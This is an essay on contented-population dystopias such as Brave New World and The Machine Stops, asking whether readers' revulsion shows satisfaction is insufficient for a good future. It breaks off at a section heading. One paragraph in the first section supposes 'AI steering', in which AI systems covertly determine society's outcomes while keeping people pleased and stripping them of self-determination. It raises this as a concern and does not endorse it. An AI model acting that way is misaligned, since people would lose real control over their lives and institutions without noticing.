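# Contented-population dystopias: does readers' revulsion show that satisfaction is not enough for a good future?

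## What is a contented-population dystopia, and what is in dispute?

Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World* is set in a World State of the distant future where nearly everyone is content. In chapter 6 (Distributed Proofreaders Canada edition), a misfit named Bernard Marx asks his companion, Lenina Crowne, whether she wishes she were free. She answers that she is free, "free to have the most wonderful time", and that everybody is happy nowadays. Bernard laughs at the last part because he knows the state starts teaching children that sentence when they are five. He asks whether she would like to be happy in her own way rather than everybody else's, and she says she doesn't know what he means.

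Nobody has threatened Lenina, and she means what she says. Many readers still find the exchange chilling, and some conclude from their reaction that satisfaction cannot be enough for a good life or a good future, because Lenina's world is full of it and is plainly bad. Others are less sure what the reaction shows. In a review of the novel, quoted in *Brave New World at 75* (Nicol 2007), the philosopher Bertrand Russell described trying to persuade himself that Huxley's orderly world would be better than the real one. He said he could sometimes think so but never feel it.

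A contented-population dystopia is a story about a society whose members are mostly satisfied, written so that the reader judges the society bad. The word "dystopia" is older than the genre. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, John Stuart Mill used it in the House of Commons in 1868 for policies he thought too bad to be practicable. For the modern literary sense, the University of Brighton's *Theses on Dystopia* starts from the scholar Lyman Tower Sargent's definition of a dystopia as an imaginary society, described in considerable detail, that the author meant readers of the time to see as considerably worse than their own.

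Sargent's definition does not depend on what the residents think of their society, so a dystopia can have a happy population. The definition also requires the author to intend readers to disapprove of the society, so their disapproval is weak evidence by itself.

Critics disagree about which books qualify. Claeys (2010), in *The Origins of Dystopia*, grants that one reader's utopia can be another's dystopia. Panagopoulos (2016), in *Brave New World and the Scientific Dictatorship*, asks whether Huxley's novel is a dystopia, and argues that nothing in its society would have made Huxley uncomfortable, given his elitism, eugenic theories and tastes in drugs and sex. Booker (2021), in *Aldous Huxley*, thinks the World State is clearly dystopian but has also solved many of the problems of Huxley's day, so readers have to look at every aspect of it from both sides.

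In the more familiar kind of dystopia, rulers control people through fear. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) is the standard example. In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) contrasted it with his own imagined state. Orwell's rulers rely almost entirely on punishment and the dread of it. In Huxley's state, punishment is infrequent and generally mild, and the government achieves nearly perfect control by rewarding the behaviour it wants, manipulating bodies and minds with very little violence, and standardising people genetically. Huxley thought reward was also more effective than punishment in the long run, because punishment stops a behaviour temporarily without removing the wish to engage in it.

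The difference affects what a reader's disapproval can be about. Someone who cares only about how people feel has strong reason to condemn the government in Orwell's novel, because its characters are frightened and wretched, but much less reason to condemn the World State. The two kinds of dystopia overlap, though. Even in the World State, Bernard's superior threatens him with a transfer to Iceland, and Huxley saw a mixture in the Soviet Union of 1958, where the state rewarded its scientists and managers handsomely and ruled the people at the bottom mainly by punishment.

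### Wells and the line of stories after him

Most of the early examples respond to H. G. Wells, usually critically. According to Claeys, Wells began in the 1890s with dark forecasts such as *The Time Machine* (1895) and *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899). From 1901 he devoted himself to promoting a world state guided by a superior class. *A Modern Utopia* (1905) and *Men Like Gods* (1923) belong to this second, hopeful phase, and it was this phase that provoked other writers.

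In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined humanity living underground in single rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies everything at the touch of a button. In the preface to a later collection, cited in Kohn's (1996) entry on the story in a medical humanities database, Forster called the story a counterblast to "one of the heavens of H.G.Wells". He did not say there which heaven he meant, and accounts differ. *When Did E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" Become Science Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2020) identifies it as *A Modern Utopia*, while Glenn (2019), in *Best 1909 Adventures (7)*, identifies it as *When the Sleeper Wakes*. *A Modern Utopia* seems likelier, because Claeys describes the society of *When the Sleeper Wakes* as a slave state under a usurper, which Forster would be unlikely to call a heaven.

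The Russian novelist Yevgeny Zamyatin, who edited Wells's novels in Russian, wrote *We* in 1921, and an English translation appeared in 1924. Its citizens have numbers instead of names and live in glass houses. The state tortures those who resist, the "enemies of happiness", so *We* falls between the two kinds of dystopia. Orwell suspected Huxley of having taken *Brave New World* from *We*, which Huxley denied having read. In *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, Farrell (2023) is struck by how close some details are but traces much of what the two books share back to Wells.

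In a 1960 interview, *The Art of Fiction No. 24* in The Paris Review, Huxley said that *Brave New World* started as a parody of Wells's *Men Like Gods* and got out of hand. In Wells's novel, a party of Englishmen strays into a parallel world whose people have abolished parliament, private wealth, police and prisons, and Wells meant his readers to admire them. In *Utopias, Positive and Negative*, the text of a 1962 address, Huxley (1963) recalled an "almost pathological reaction" to the book's optimism and said he had decided to write a "derisive parody" before he finished reading. He then found the idea of a utopia in reverse so rich that he forgot about Wells and wrote his own book in earnest. Huxley gave both accounts about thirty years later, and in the address he misdated Wells's novel by seven years. But in 1931, while he was still writing, he told a friend that his subject was "the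 horror of the Wellsian Utopia and a revolt against it", which supports the gist of the later accounts.

The parody explains only part of the result. Wells wanted a disinterested elite to improve the species and free it from drudgery and business interests, whereas the World State's rulers want stable production and consumption. Farrell points out that Huxley believed at the time that eugenics, central control by an elite and propaganda might be necessary to save civilisation. On this reading, Huxley was attacking the World State's use of those tools more than the tools themselves.

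Huxley's last novel, *Island* (1962), was a sincere utopia, and he noted in the address that some critics had reacted to it much as he had once reacted to *Men Like Gods*. He called this poetic justice. The critics' reaction is also a small piece of evidence that at least some readers recoil from a happy society even when its author recommends it.

The theme had reached American magazines before Huxley, and it spread after him. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Dystopias* lists "The City of the Living Dead" (1930) by Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt, in which people lie in mechanical wombs and live in dream worlds that machines supply. Ray Bradbury published *Fahrenheit 451* as a magazine story in 1951 and as a book in 1953. Its firemen burn books, and Bradbury keeps the rulers anonymous to concentrate on the means of control. In a 1967 *Star Trek* episode, which Booker compares with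 *Brave New World*, plant spores give a group of colonists perfect health and complete contentment until the ship's captain ends it. Lois Lowry's *The Giver* (1993) brought the theme to children, with a calm and orderly community that has given up its memories of the past. EBSCO describes most fictional dystopias as seemingly utopian societies with a fatal flaw. That description fits Lowry's community and the World State far better than it fits Orwell's Britain.

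### What it means to call the residents satisfied

"Satisfied" covers several conditions that usually go together in ordinary life and that these stories pull apart. Huxley's novel (again in the Distributed Proofreaders Canada text) and Forster's story supply an example of each:

- Pleasure: Lenina insists to Bernard that their night together was fun.
- Absence of distress: Lenina swallows half a gramme of soma, the state's drug, and sits serenely through an official's tedious lecture.
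- Approval of one's life and of how things are: passengers on an airship agree about how far humanity has advanced, thanks to the Machine.
- Getting what one wants: Forster's main character, Vashti, presses a button, and food, music or a hot bath arrives.

Vashti shows that someone can approve of a society while taking little pleasure in it. She reveres the Machine and kisses its instruction book, yet she answers most of her callers with irritation, finds the new food horrible and dislikes her bed. Bernard shows that pleasure can also come without approval. He agrees, in a miserable voice, that the night was the greatest fun, but he had wanted it to end differently. Even Lenina bursts into tears above the Channel, though she never takes back her approval. Critics disagree about what the World State mainly gives its people. Farrell sees a relentless regime of vapid pleasure, while Booker sees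 numbness, in which nobody is ever unhappy or joyful.

Getting what one wants differs from pleasure, calm and approval of how things are because it depends on facts outside the person's mind. Suppose a mother wants her son to be safe, and the authorities tell her that he is, but he is dead. She is calm and approves of her life, but she has not got what she wanted and will never find out. Since deception is common in these stories, it is better to use "satisfaction" only for the other three, which residents can feel and judge for themselves, and to treat whether they have what they want as a separate question.

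### The sufficiency claim

The reader's revulsion is supposed to refute the claim that if everyone is and stays satisfied, the future is good, whatever else is missing. This can be called the sufficiency claim. Someone who rejects it denies only that satisfaction is enough, and may still think that satisfaction matters enormously, or even that no future could be good without it.

The words "and stays" matter because a defender of the sufficiency claim can agree that comfort which ends in catastrophe is bad. The hard case for the claim is comfort that lasts. Forster's Machine breaks down, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the story's argument halfhearted because Forster dwells on what happens when the Machine fails and says less about the horrors of living with it while it works.

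Sargent's definition of dystopia is comparative, since the imagined society has to look worse than the reader's own. The claim that satisfaction is sufficient for a good future makes no such comparison. A reader might think the World State better than the Europe of 1932, which was in a depression and still remembered the First World War, and yet refuse to call it good. A reader in a fortunate country might think the World State worse than their own society but still good enough.

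The claim also combines two ideas, one of which could be true and the other false. The first is that a person who is and stays satisfied has a life that goes well for her. The second is that a future in which everyone is and stays satisfied is a good future.

If the first idea is true, a last generation of humans who were satisfied to the end and wanted no children would all have lives that went well for them. Humanity would then die out, and everything that later people might have made or discovered would be lost. Many people would call that a bad future even though no one in it had a bad life. Huxley's World State raises a similar difficulty, because it stunts its lowest castes before birth and conditions them to enjoy their work. Someone could accept that these workers' lives go well for them and still think that treating them this way is an injustice that counts against the society as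 a whole.

A reader can also hold the reverse view, that satisfaction is not enough for a person's life to go well but is enough for the future to be good. Such a reader might think Lenina has a poor life because she has never had the chance to find out what she might have cared about. But the reader also remembers that the World State arose after a nine-year war with anthrax bombs and an economic collapse, and believes a future is good if nobody in it suffers.

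A reader's revulsion may be a judgement about a life ("I should hate to be Lenina") or about the world as a whole ("What a waste of a world"), and it is often unclear which. A reader could make the second judgement while envying everyone who lives in that world.

Artificial intelligence makes this a practical question. AI systems might come to determine how a society's affairs turn out while parliaments, courts and company boards keep their formal authority, an arrangement that can be called AI steering. The systems might keep people healthy, occupied and pleased, and people might lose, without objecting, their self-determination, meaning the real power to shape their own lives and institutions. Huxley's 1958 argument that reward controls people better than fear does is a reason to take this possibility seriously. If he was right, a steered society would have little use for fear, and its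 residents would probably answer questions about their lives much as Lenina answers Bernard. If the sufficiency claim is true, their continued satisfaction would be enough to make the society a good one, but if it is false, something could be badly wrong that none of them could report.

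## How do people live and feel in these stories?

Contented-population dystopias can test whether satisfaction is enough for a good future only if their residents really are satisfied. Some of the stories describe pleasure almost everywhere, while others describe people who praise their society but are visibly miserable in it. *Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) explains most fully how a state could make a whole population content. Most of the first two chapters is a guided tour of the Central London Hatchery and Conditioning Centre, where staff grow citizens in bottles. The Director who leads the tour tells his students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

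### How the World State produces contentment

The work starts at fertilisation. Staff sort the embryos into five castes, from Alpha at the top to Epsilon at the bottom. Each Alpha or Beta develops from its own egg. Eggs for the three lower castes go through Bokanovsky's Process, in which staff interrupt their growth with X-rays, cold and alcohol, causing each egg to bud into as many as ninety-six identical embryos. The Director calls this a major instrument of social stability, because one egg can supply the workforce of a small factory.

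Staff then fit each embryo to a job. They deprive lower-caste embryos of oxygen by slowing the pumps that feed them, which stunts the brain first and then the skeleton. Embryos bound for the tropics pass through hot and cool tunnels. Hard X-rays make the cool ones unpleasant, so the embryos come out with a horror of cold. Future rocket engineers get more blood-surrogate when their bottles are upside down, so they grow up truly happy only when standing on their heads. The planners decide what work needs doing and then produce people who want to do it, whereas people ordinarily look for work that suits the wants they already have.

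Nurses put a group of eight-month-old Deltas on the floor in front of picture books and bowls of roses, and the babies crawl towards them, gurgling with pleasure. The head nurse presses one lever to sound a siren and another to give the babies electric shocks through the floor. After two hundred repetitions they will hate books and flowers for life. The hatred of books protects the rest of the conditioning, since a Delta might read something that undid it. The hatred of flowers is meant to increase consumption. The state once taught the lower castes to love the countryside so that they would pay to travel there, but they bought nothing once there. It now teaches them to dislike nature and to love country sports that need elaborate equipment.

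Sleep-teaching provides the subtler conditioning. The Director explains that early researchers failed when they used it to teach facts. One boy could recite a sentence about the Nile being the longest river in Africa, but could not say which river was the longest. It works for attitudes because the sleeper doesn't need to understand anything. Beta children hear that Alphas work too hard, that Gammas are stupid and that they are glad to be Betas, 120 times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months. The line about everybody being happy, which Lenina repeats to Bernard, plays 150 times every night for twelve years, or about 657,000 times. She would believe it whether or not it was true, so her sincerity is poor evidence for it.

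Children also learn not to mind death. From the age of eighteen months they spend two mornings a week in a hospital for the dying, where they find the best toys and get chocolate cream whenever somebody dies.

Adults need less teaching, and the state concentrates on keeping them from feeling anything strongly. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, tells the students that feeling arises in the interval between a desire and its fulfilment, so the government shortens the interval. It has abolished the family and made promiscuity a social duty. When Mond asks whether any student has ever had to wait a long time for something he wanted, one says he once waited nearly four weeks for a girl, and that it was horrible. In the evenings people go to the "feelies", films that the audience can also smell and touch. In the one Huxley describes, a man loses his conditioning after a blow on the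 head, falls in love with one woman to the exclusion of all others, and kidnaps her. Three Alphas rescue her and he is sent to be reconditioned, so the audience gets thrills and a warning against attachment.

People take soma for whatever distress remains. The drug brings euphoria and pleasant hallucinations with no hangover. Lower-caste workers queue for four half-gramme tablets at the end of each working day, and six on Saturdays. Doctors also prescribe substitutes for experiences that the state has removed. Women take a Pregnancy Substitute, and a treatment called Violent Passion Surrogate reproduces the body chemistry of fear and rage.

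All this is supposed to leave nobody unhappy, but the Controllers keep islands for people on whom it doesn't work. Mond considers sending a biologist to St Helena for writing a paper on purpose in nature. He thinks the paper is masterly but forbids its publication, because it might lead some of the cleverer citizens to stop believing that happiness is the highest good and to look for that good in the enlargement of knowledge instead. Privately, he thinks they could well be right. Farrell notes that Mond regards exile as a reward, since the islands hold the most interesting men and women in the world.

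In its early years the state machine-gunned eight hundred people at Golders Green who wanted a simple life, and gassed two thousand lovers of the old culture at the British Museum. Mond tells the students about both massacres and says the Controllers later realised that force was no good and that conditioning was slower but much surer.

### The debate between Mond and the Savage

John, who challenges this order, grew up outside it. His mother, Linda, is a Beta who got lost while visiting a reservation in New Mexico, where the state leaves people to live in the old way, and she gave birth to him there. He grew up reading Shakespeare among people who never accepted him. Bernard brings John and Linda back to London, partly to ruin the Director, who is John's father and is about to exile Bernard. Fashionable Londoners call John "the Savage" and compete to meet him. He vomits at the sight of a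 factory staffed by sets of twins. After Linda dies, he tries to throw away some hospital workers' soma ration. The workers riot until the police calm them with clouds of soma and a recorded speech. The police take John to Mond, along with Bernard and Helmholtz Watson, a propaganda writer who has joined in.

In chapter 16 of *Brave New World* (OpenTextBC, 2014), the three men wait in the Controller's study, and Helmholtz laughs that it is more like a party than a trial. Mond, the Controller, knows Shakespeare by heart and keeps forbidden books in his safe. Bloom recounts in *Aldous Huxley's Brave New World* (2004) that Mond had to choose as a young man between exile and giving up his pursuit of knowledge. He had been a physicist, and he gave up physics to govern. He therefore knows what his people are missing, and he argues that they are better off without it.

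The Savage asks Mond why nobody writes anything like *Othello*, and Mond replies that nobody could, because tragedy needs an unstable society. His people are safe, healthy and unafraid of death. They "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". LitCharts' *Brave New World* notes that Mond also thinks people who have never suffered could not understand great art. He readily agrees that *Othello* is better than the feelies, but he thinks stability is worth the loss.

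Mond then explains why the bargain looks worse than it is. Real happiness seems squalid beside the things people invent to make up for misery, he argues, and contentment lacks the glamour of a struggle against misfortune or temptation. "Happiness is never grand," he says. This may be his best point, because it applies to the reader as well as to the Savage. A reader who finds Lenina's life contemptible may be judging how it looks from outside rather than how it feels to her.

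The Savage asks why the state, which can make whatever people it likes, does not make everyone an Alpha. Mond answers by describing an experiment in which the Controllers cleared Cyprus of its inhabitants and settled it with twenty-two thousand Alphas, who received all the farm and factory equipment they needed and complete control of their own affairs. Nobody would work the land properly. Those with menial jobs schemed to get better ones, and those with good jobs schemed to keep them. Within six years the island was in civil war, and after nineteen thousand had died, the survivors unanimously asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond concludes that the best population is like an iceberg, with eight-ninths of it below the waterline. He adds that the people below are happier than those above. They like their work, which is light and childishly simple, and after seven and a half hours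 of it they have soma, games, sex and the feelies.

The Cyprus experiment is weaker evidence than Mond thinks. The state had bred and trained the colonists to expect Alpha work, so their quarrels show only what happens when people with that upbringing have to share out drudgery. People with a different upbringing might take turns. Mond also weakens his own case by saying that the state could easily cut the lower castes' day to three or four hours and has thousands of plans for saving labour. He says it ignores these plans for the workers' sake, because a trial of the four-hour day in Ireland led to unrest and more soma use. But if much of the Epsilons' work exists to keep them occupied, the need for that work cannot justify making Epsilons. Mond's best reply would be that the colonists fought over rank as much as over drudgery, and that machines would leave them just as much rank to fight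 over.

Mond's argument from history is stronger. People accepted control after the Nine Years' War because truth and beauty had seemed worth little while anthrax bombs were falling. Science had to be restricted too, since any discovery might upset the new order. Mond admits that this was not good for truth, but says it was good for happiness, and that happiness requires sacrifice. He too gave up his scientific work, which he sometimes misses, and he calls other people's happiness a hard master.

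Bernard breaks down during the interview and has to leave the room. Helmholtz accepts exile and asks for a bad climate because he thinks he would write better with plenty of wind and storms. Mond offers him the Falklands.

In chapter 17 of Brave New World, the Savage and the Controller, Mustapha Mond, argue about God and heroism. Mond maintains that people turned to religion when youth and prosperity failed them, and his people keep both until the end. He calls heroism a symptom of political inefficiency, since it arises when there are wars to fight or loyalties to choose between. The Savage objects that "nothing costs enough here." Mond offers him the Violent Passion Surrogate, which he says has all the tonic effects of murdering Desdemona without the inconveniences. The Savage replies that he likes the inconveniences, and that he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin.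 Mond says he is claiming the right to be unhappy, which includes the right to grow old and ugly, have cancer and syphilis, go hungry, catch typhoid and live in fear of tomorrow. After a long silence, the Savage says he claims them all.

The Savage's answer is a fine one about his own life, but it settles much less about how Mond should have governed two billion people. The Savage claims typhoid only for himself and does not explain why a child who would rather be well should have to risk it. Shortly afterwards, the Savage asks to go to the islands with his friends, and Mond refuses, saying that he wants to continue the experiment. A ruler who cared only for happiness would have had no obvious reason to refuse.

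The Savage moves to an abandoned lighthouse, where he grows food and whips himself. Reporters find him, crowds follow, and the visit of one crowd turns into an orgy in which he takes part. He hangs himself the next day. (Huxley later thought it the book's most serious defect that he had offered the Savage only two ways to live, both of them mad.)

In the debate, the Savage never denies that the residents are satisfied. He asks whether the people below the waterline are happy, is told that they are, and objects to their work instead. Earlier he had told Bernard that he would rather be unhappy than have the "false, lying happiness" Bernard was enjoying in London, which is a complaint about the quality of the happiness. In these two chapters, the residents' satisfaction is close to a stipulation, a fact the author asks the reader to take as given. It is less clear-cut in the rest of the novel.

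### Life inside the Machine

Nobody in *The Machine Stops* defends the Machine as well as Mond defends the World State, and its people gain less from their obedience. They live underground in hexagonal rooms, like the cells of a beehive. When Forster introduces Vashti, she is listening to music and is annoyed because a bell has interrupted her. The caller is her son Kuno, and she allows him five minutes. She knows several thousand people, all through the Machine. After the call, she gives a ten-minute lecture on Australian music from her armchair to an audience who are also in armchairs. Nobody has much reason to travel, because every place on earth is now the same.

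Vashti lives for ideas, by which she means remarks about other people's remarks. One admired lecturer warns his audience that love and fear contaminate first-hand ideas, and recommends second-hand or, better, tenth-hand ones. He wants students of the French Revolution to learn his view of one commentator's view of another's, and so on through about eight names to something Mirabeau said. An essay in UnHerd points out that Vashti and her circle long for new ideas and that demand far exceeds supply. Ideas are scarce because these people avoid direct experience. When Vashti flies over the Caucasus to see Kuno, she glances at the mountains, finds no ideas in them and pulls down the blind.

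Vashti makes the journey only because Kuno insists on talking to her face to face. She hates the trip, and the light frightens her. When a flight attendant puts out a hand to stop her falling, she is outraged, because people no longer touch one another. Kuno's room is identical to hers.

Vashti's son has asked her to come because the authorities have threatened him with Homelessness, which means putting a person out on the surface of the earth, where the air is believed to kill. They threatened him because he had gone there alone without a permit. He had trained his feeble body by walking up and down the platform outside his room, then found an old ventilation shaft and climbed it. He came out, wearing a respirator, in a grassy hollow in Wessex and saw low hills that seemed to him alive but asleep. The Machine's Mending Apparatus, a mass of long white worms, dragged him back down. He tells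 her that a woman on the surface came to help him and that the worms killed her. Vashti thinks he is mad and goes home.

The authorities then abolish respirators so nobody can follow him. Few people mind, because advanced thinkers such as Vashti had always thought that visits to the surface were foolish and vulgar and produced no ideas. Worship of the Machine, which had been a private habit, becomes respectable and then more or less compulsory. According to a university library's summary of Forster's story, people have by now forgotten that human beings built the Machine. There is still a Central Committee, but no living person understands the whole system.

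Vashti approves of her society as firmly as anyone in these books, and the narrator says her life goes on peacefully for some years. Yet the same passage contains the story's most striking sign of distress, which is that she sometimes applies for euthanasia after an unsuccessful lecture. The Machine refuses because the death rate must not exceed the birth rate.

The breakdown begins with small defects, such as gasping noises in the music, stinking bathwater and mouldy artificial fruit. People complain, then get used to each defect and stop noticing it, which is one reason nobody acts in time. Then beds fail to appear, and one day the whole communication system goes dead. The Machine's hum stops too, and the silence kills thousands who have heard the hum since birth. Vashti opens her door and finds the tunnel full of dying people. Kuno has made his way to her, and they are together when an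 airship crashes through the city. Before they die, he tells her that there are people living on the surface who will begin again. Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* reads the two as a quietly heroic pair, which fits the end of the story better than the beginning.

### *We*, *Fahrenheit 451* and *The Giver*

D-503, the mathematician who narrates Zamyatin's *We*, is building a spaceship to carry the One State's happiness to other planets, and he begins his diary by praising the State. Everyone rises, eats and works by the same timetable, and people book sexual partners with pink coupons. A poet friend tells him that Adam and Eve had to choose between happiness without freedom and freedom without happiness, and foolishly chose freedom. D-503 agrees until he falls in love with a rebel, I-330. He becomes frantic with jealousy, and a doctor tells him he has developed a soul. Citizens vote unanimously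 each year for their ruler, the Benefactor, but this time thousands raise their hands against him. The State responds with a compulsory operation that destroys the imagination. After undergoing it, D-503 betrays the rebels and watches calmly as torturers pump the air out of a glass bell with I-330 inside. People are still fighting in the city when the diary ends.

In Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*, the fireman Guy Montag burns books for a living and believes he is happy until Clarisse, a young neighbour, asks him whether he is. That night he finds that his wife, Mildred, has swallowed a bottle of sleeping pills. The two men who pump her stomach are technicians, because the job no longer requires a doctor, and they say they get nine or ten such cases a night. In the morning Mildred remembers nothing and wants a fourth wall-sized television. Montag's captain, Beatty, later defends the system much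 as Mond might have, claiming that the public gave up reading of its own accord before the government banned anything, and that firemen protect people from the unhappiness that conflicting ideas cause. But the young people Clarisse knows are killing each other with guns and cars, and when Montag reads a poem aloud to Mildred's friends, one of them sobs without knowing why. Montag kills Beatty and escapes to a band of wanderers who have memorised books. Bombers then destroy the city in a war its people have hardly noticed.

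Lowry's *The Giver* is much quieter. Its community has given up colour, weather and hills, along with its memories of the past. A Committee of Elders assigns jobs, spouses and children, and families discuss their feelings every evening. A daily pill suppresses sexual desire. People are courteous, calm and apparently content. Twelve-year-old Jonas learns what they have lost when the Elders choose him as the next Receiver, the one person who keeps the community's old memories and uses them to advise it. The old man who trains him passes on memories of snow, war, pain and love. The community also "releases" old people, persistent rule-breakers and babies who fail to thrive. Jonas learns what this means when he watches a recording of his kindly father killing the smaller of two newborn twins with a needle and cheerfully saying goodbye to it. When the community decides to release an infant who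 has been staying with the family, Jonas runs away with him. Lowry leaves it unclear whether they survive.

### Are the residents satisfied?

The table compares the five stories. Its column of further wrongs lists confounding features, which are wrongs that could be enough to explain a reader's revulsion, whatever the reader thinks about satisfaction.

| Story | What residents feel | What they lack | Who rules | Do residents know? | Further wrongs | Ending |
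|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brave New World* | Pleasure, calm and approval in most; misery in a few of the upper castes | Families, lasting love, serious art, history, free science | Ten World Controllers | They know who rules and that conditioning exists, but little of what they have lost | Stunted embryos, shocks to infants, castes, past massacres | The state carries on; two misfits go into exile; the Savage kills himself |
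| *The Machine Stops* | Reverence and approval, with constant irritation | Touch, fresh air, physical strength, experience of their own | A Central Committee in name, the Machine in practice | No; they have forgotten that people made the Machine | Killing of strong infants, Homelessness, the attack on the surface woman | The Machine fails and the city dies; people survive above ground |
| *We* | Pride in some, secret dissent in thousands | Privacy, free love, in the end imagination | The Benefactor | Yes; the state boasts of having abolished freedom | Torture, executions, compulsory brain surgery | The narrator submits; the revolt is undecided |
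| *Fahrenheit 451* | Distraction, with despair close beneath it | Books, conversation, time to think | An anonymous government, with firemen to enforce its rules | They know about the ban on books but ignore the coming war | Burning of homes, a lethal mechanical hound, casual killing | War destroys the city; the readers survive |
| *The Giver* | Calm, courtesy, mild pleasure | Colour, memory, love, choice of work and spouse | A Committee of Elders | They know the rules but mostly not what release is | Killing of infants, old people and rule-breakers | Jonas escapes; his fate is unclear |

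None of the five stories simply presents everyone as satisfied. *Fahrenheit 451* is the furthest from doing so. Ambulance crews in one city see nine or ten overdoses a night, so the population is not content, and Beatty's talk of happiness is official optimism. In *We*, thousands of people vote against the government, and it operates on its citizens' brains, which it would not need to do if everyone were satisfied. The residents become placid after the operation, but the book ends within days, so the reader never sees the resulting society.

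*The Machine Stops* is harder to classify, because Vashti approves of her way of life but feels little pleasure or calm. She asks for euthanasia more than once, and the Machine has a policy for such requests, so they are hard to dismiss as passing moods. She may also be typical, since she shares her society's mainstream opinions exactly.

*The Giver* comes much closer to universal contentment. Apart from Jonas, the old Receiver and a few people in trouble with the rules, nobody in the community appears unhappy. But ten years before the story begins, an earlier trainee found the memories unbearable and asked for release. When she died, the memories she had received went back to the community and caused panic. Contentment there depends on one or two people doing all the suffering, so it is not universal even when the system works as planned.

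The evidence from *Brave New World* is mixed. Huxley names very few unhappy residents in a world of two billion people, and they are unhappy for different reasons.

Bernard's unhappiness is the weakest evidence against the World State, because a Controller could reasonably blame it on a manufacturing fault and promise to do better. He is eight centimetres too short for an Alpha, people laugh at him, and he resents it. When the Savage's fame makes him popular, he finds the world quite satisfactory, and when the popularity vanishes he weeps and takes four tablets of soma. Farrell traces Bernard's rebelliousness entirely to his sense of inferiority and reports that Huxley made him less admirable while revising the manuscript.

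Helmholtz is different because he has everything the World State offers. He is handsome, popular on committees and a champion at Escalator-Squash, and he has had six hundred and forty lovers in under four years. He finds all of it second best. He feels that he has something important to say but doesn't know what it is. After his students report him for reading them verses about being alone, Bernard notices that Helmholtz seems profoundly happy despite the trouble. The state cannot easily breed out this kind of discontent, because it comes from ability and the state needs able people to run it.

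Linda suffers most on the reservation, where she has neither soma nor the training to live without it. Back in London she gets as much soma as she wants, up to twenty grammes a day, and her doctor admits privately that it will kill her in a month or two. She lies smiling at the tennis on her television until the last minutes of her life, when she cannot breathe and is terrified. For most of those weeks she is satisfied, if satisfaction depends only on how she feels, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should want such a life for her.

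Lenina's distress counts for more than Bernard's or Linda's, because nobody botched her conditioning and she has never had to live without the comforts of London. Even before she meets the Savage, she tells her friend Fanny that she hasn't been very keen on promiscuity lately. Later she falls in love with him, and the usual remedies fail. She takes soma, but between doses she still likes him. Unhappy and distracted, she cannot remember whether she has given one embryo its injection against sleeping sickness, and Huxley remarks that a young administrator will die of the disease twenty-two years later. The more conventional characters are sometimes troubled too. The Director still dreams of searching for Linda under the trees, more than twenty years after he lost her. Henry Foster, Lenina's orthodox lover, turns almost melancholy as they fly over a crematorium, then cheers himself up by saying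 that everybody is happy.

All of these people belong to the upper castes. Huxley gives very little direct evidence about the lower castes, who make up eight-ninths of the population, and the assurance that they are the happiest of all comes from Mond, who is responsible for them. CliffsNotes' *Summary and Analysis Chapter 16* sets that assurance beside an earlier scene in which an Epsilon lift operator reaches the top of a building. He sees the afternoon sun and rapturously says "Roof!", then a loudspeaker orders him back down into what Huxley calls the twilight of his habitual stupor. A reader can take this as proof that Epsilons enjoy small things intensely or that they spend most of their lives barely conscious. The man is not distressed on either reading. The Deltas at the hospital do become distressed, but only when somebody takes away their soma.

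The soma ration is ambiguous. If workers take it to make a good evening better, as Henry and Lenina do with their coffee, it adds to a satisfaction they already have. If they need it to get through the night, their satisfaction lasts only as long as the supply. Huxley describes both uses. He also mentions Benito Hoover, an Alpha so good-natured that people say he could have gone through life without touching soma, which implies that most people could not.

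In *Brave New World*, most people are satisfied nearly all the time, with chemical help, and a small minority are not. That is probably as close as any famous novel comes to the society described in the sufficiency claim, and closer than any real society has come. The residents who fit the claim best are Fanny, Benito and, on most days, Henry, and Huxley gives them only minor parts.

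## How have readers reacted, and what could their reaction prove?

Russell reviewed *Brave New World* for the London paper The New Leader in March 1932, under the title *We Don't Want to be Happy*. He described the material comforts of the World State and then wrote that such a society would still disgust every normal reader. He included himself, because he could never feel that such a world would be an improvement, even when he could think so. The printed title is about people in general, while the typescript's title, "A Manipulator's Paradise", suggests a complaint about the World State's rulers.

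In the passages that Nicol quotes, Russell gives three explanations for the feeling. First, people value happiness less than they sometimes suppose. Second, the idea of moulding people scientifically shocks them more than it should. They believe they can choose what to become, and they don't want technicians to take that choice away by drugging them before birth and whispering platitudes to them in childhood. Russell calls this irrational because people are already moulded. Embryos grow through natural causes, infants get their tastes from haphazard pleasures and pains, and adults give children moral lessons to shape their character, which is also the purpose of Huxley's whispering machines. He says people seem to accept moulding as long as it is done badly. Third, they cling to an illusion of freedom and would find life intolerable without it, though Huxley's characters live comfortably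 without it.

These explanations have opposite consequences for the claim that satisfaction is enough for a good future. If readers recoil because they care about something besides happiness, their revulsion is evidence of what matters to them, and perhaps of what actually matters. But if they recoil because they have an illusion about freedom, or because competent propaganda frightens them more than clumsy propaganda, their revulsion rests on a mistake, and someone who recognized the mistake would feel less revulsion.

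Russell's argument about moulding is the weakest part of his case. Nicol thinks Russell confuses shaping a person through experience with rebuilding the person biologically. The number of people doing the moulding also matters. An ordinary child hears from parents, teachers, friends and books that contradict one another, and can use what one says to question another. Huxley's state permits no such contradiction, and even conditions Deltas to hate the books that might supply it. A reader can object to this control without objecting to good teaching.

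Russell already had a similar world in mind when he came to Huxley's novel. The last part of his book *The Scientific Outlook* (1931) forecasts a society in which a few scientific experts hold power, sterilise most of the population and lift the restrictions on sex, as Papineau explains in *Preface*, his introduction to a later edition. In 1949 Russell called these forecasts his fears. According to McMaster University's *It's a Yoga exercise, of course*, he told his publisher that Huxley's novel merely expanded two of his chapters, and he wondered whether it was plagiarism, though Papineau finds no evidence that Huxley borrowed directly. Russell disliked such a society even when he had described it himself in a work of non-fiction, so Huxley's satire is unlikely to be the whole reason for his disgust.

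### What the other reviewers objected to

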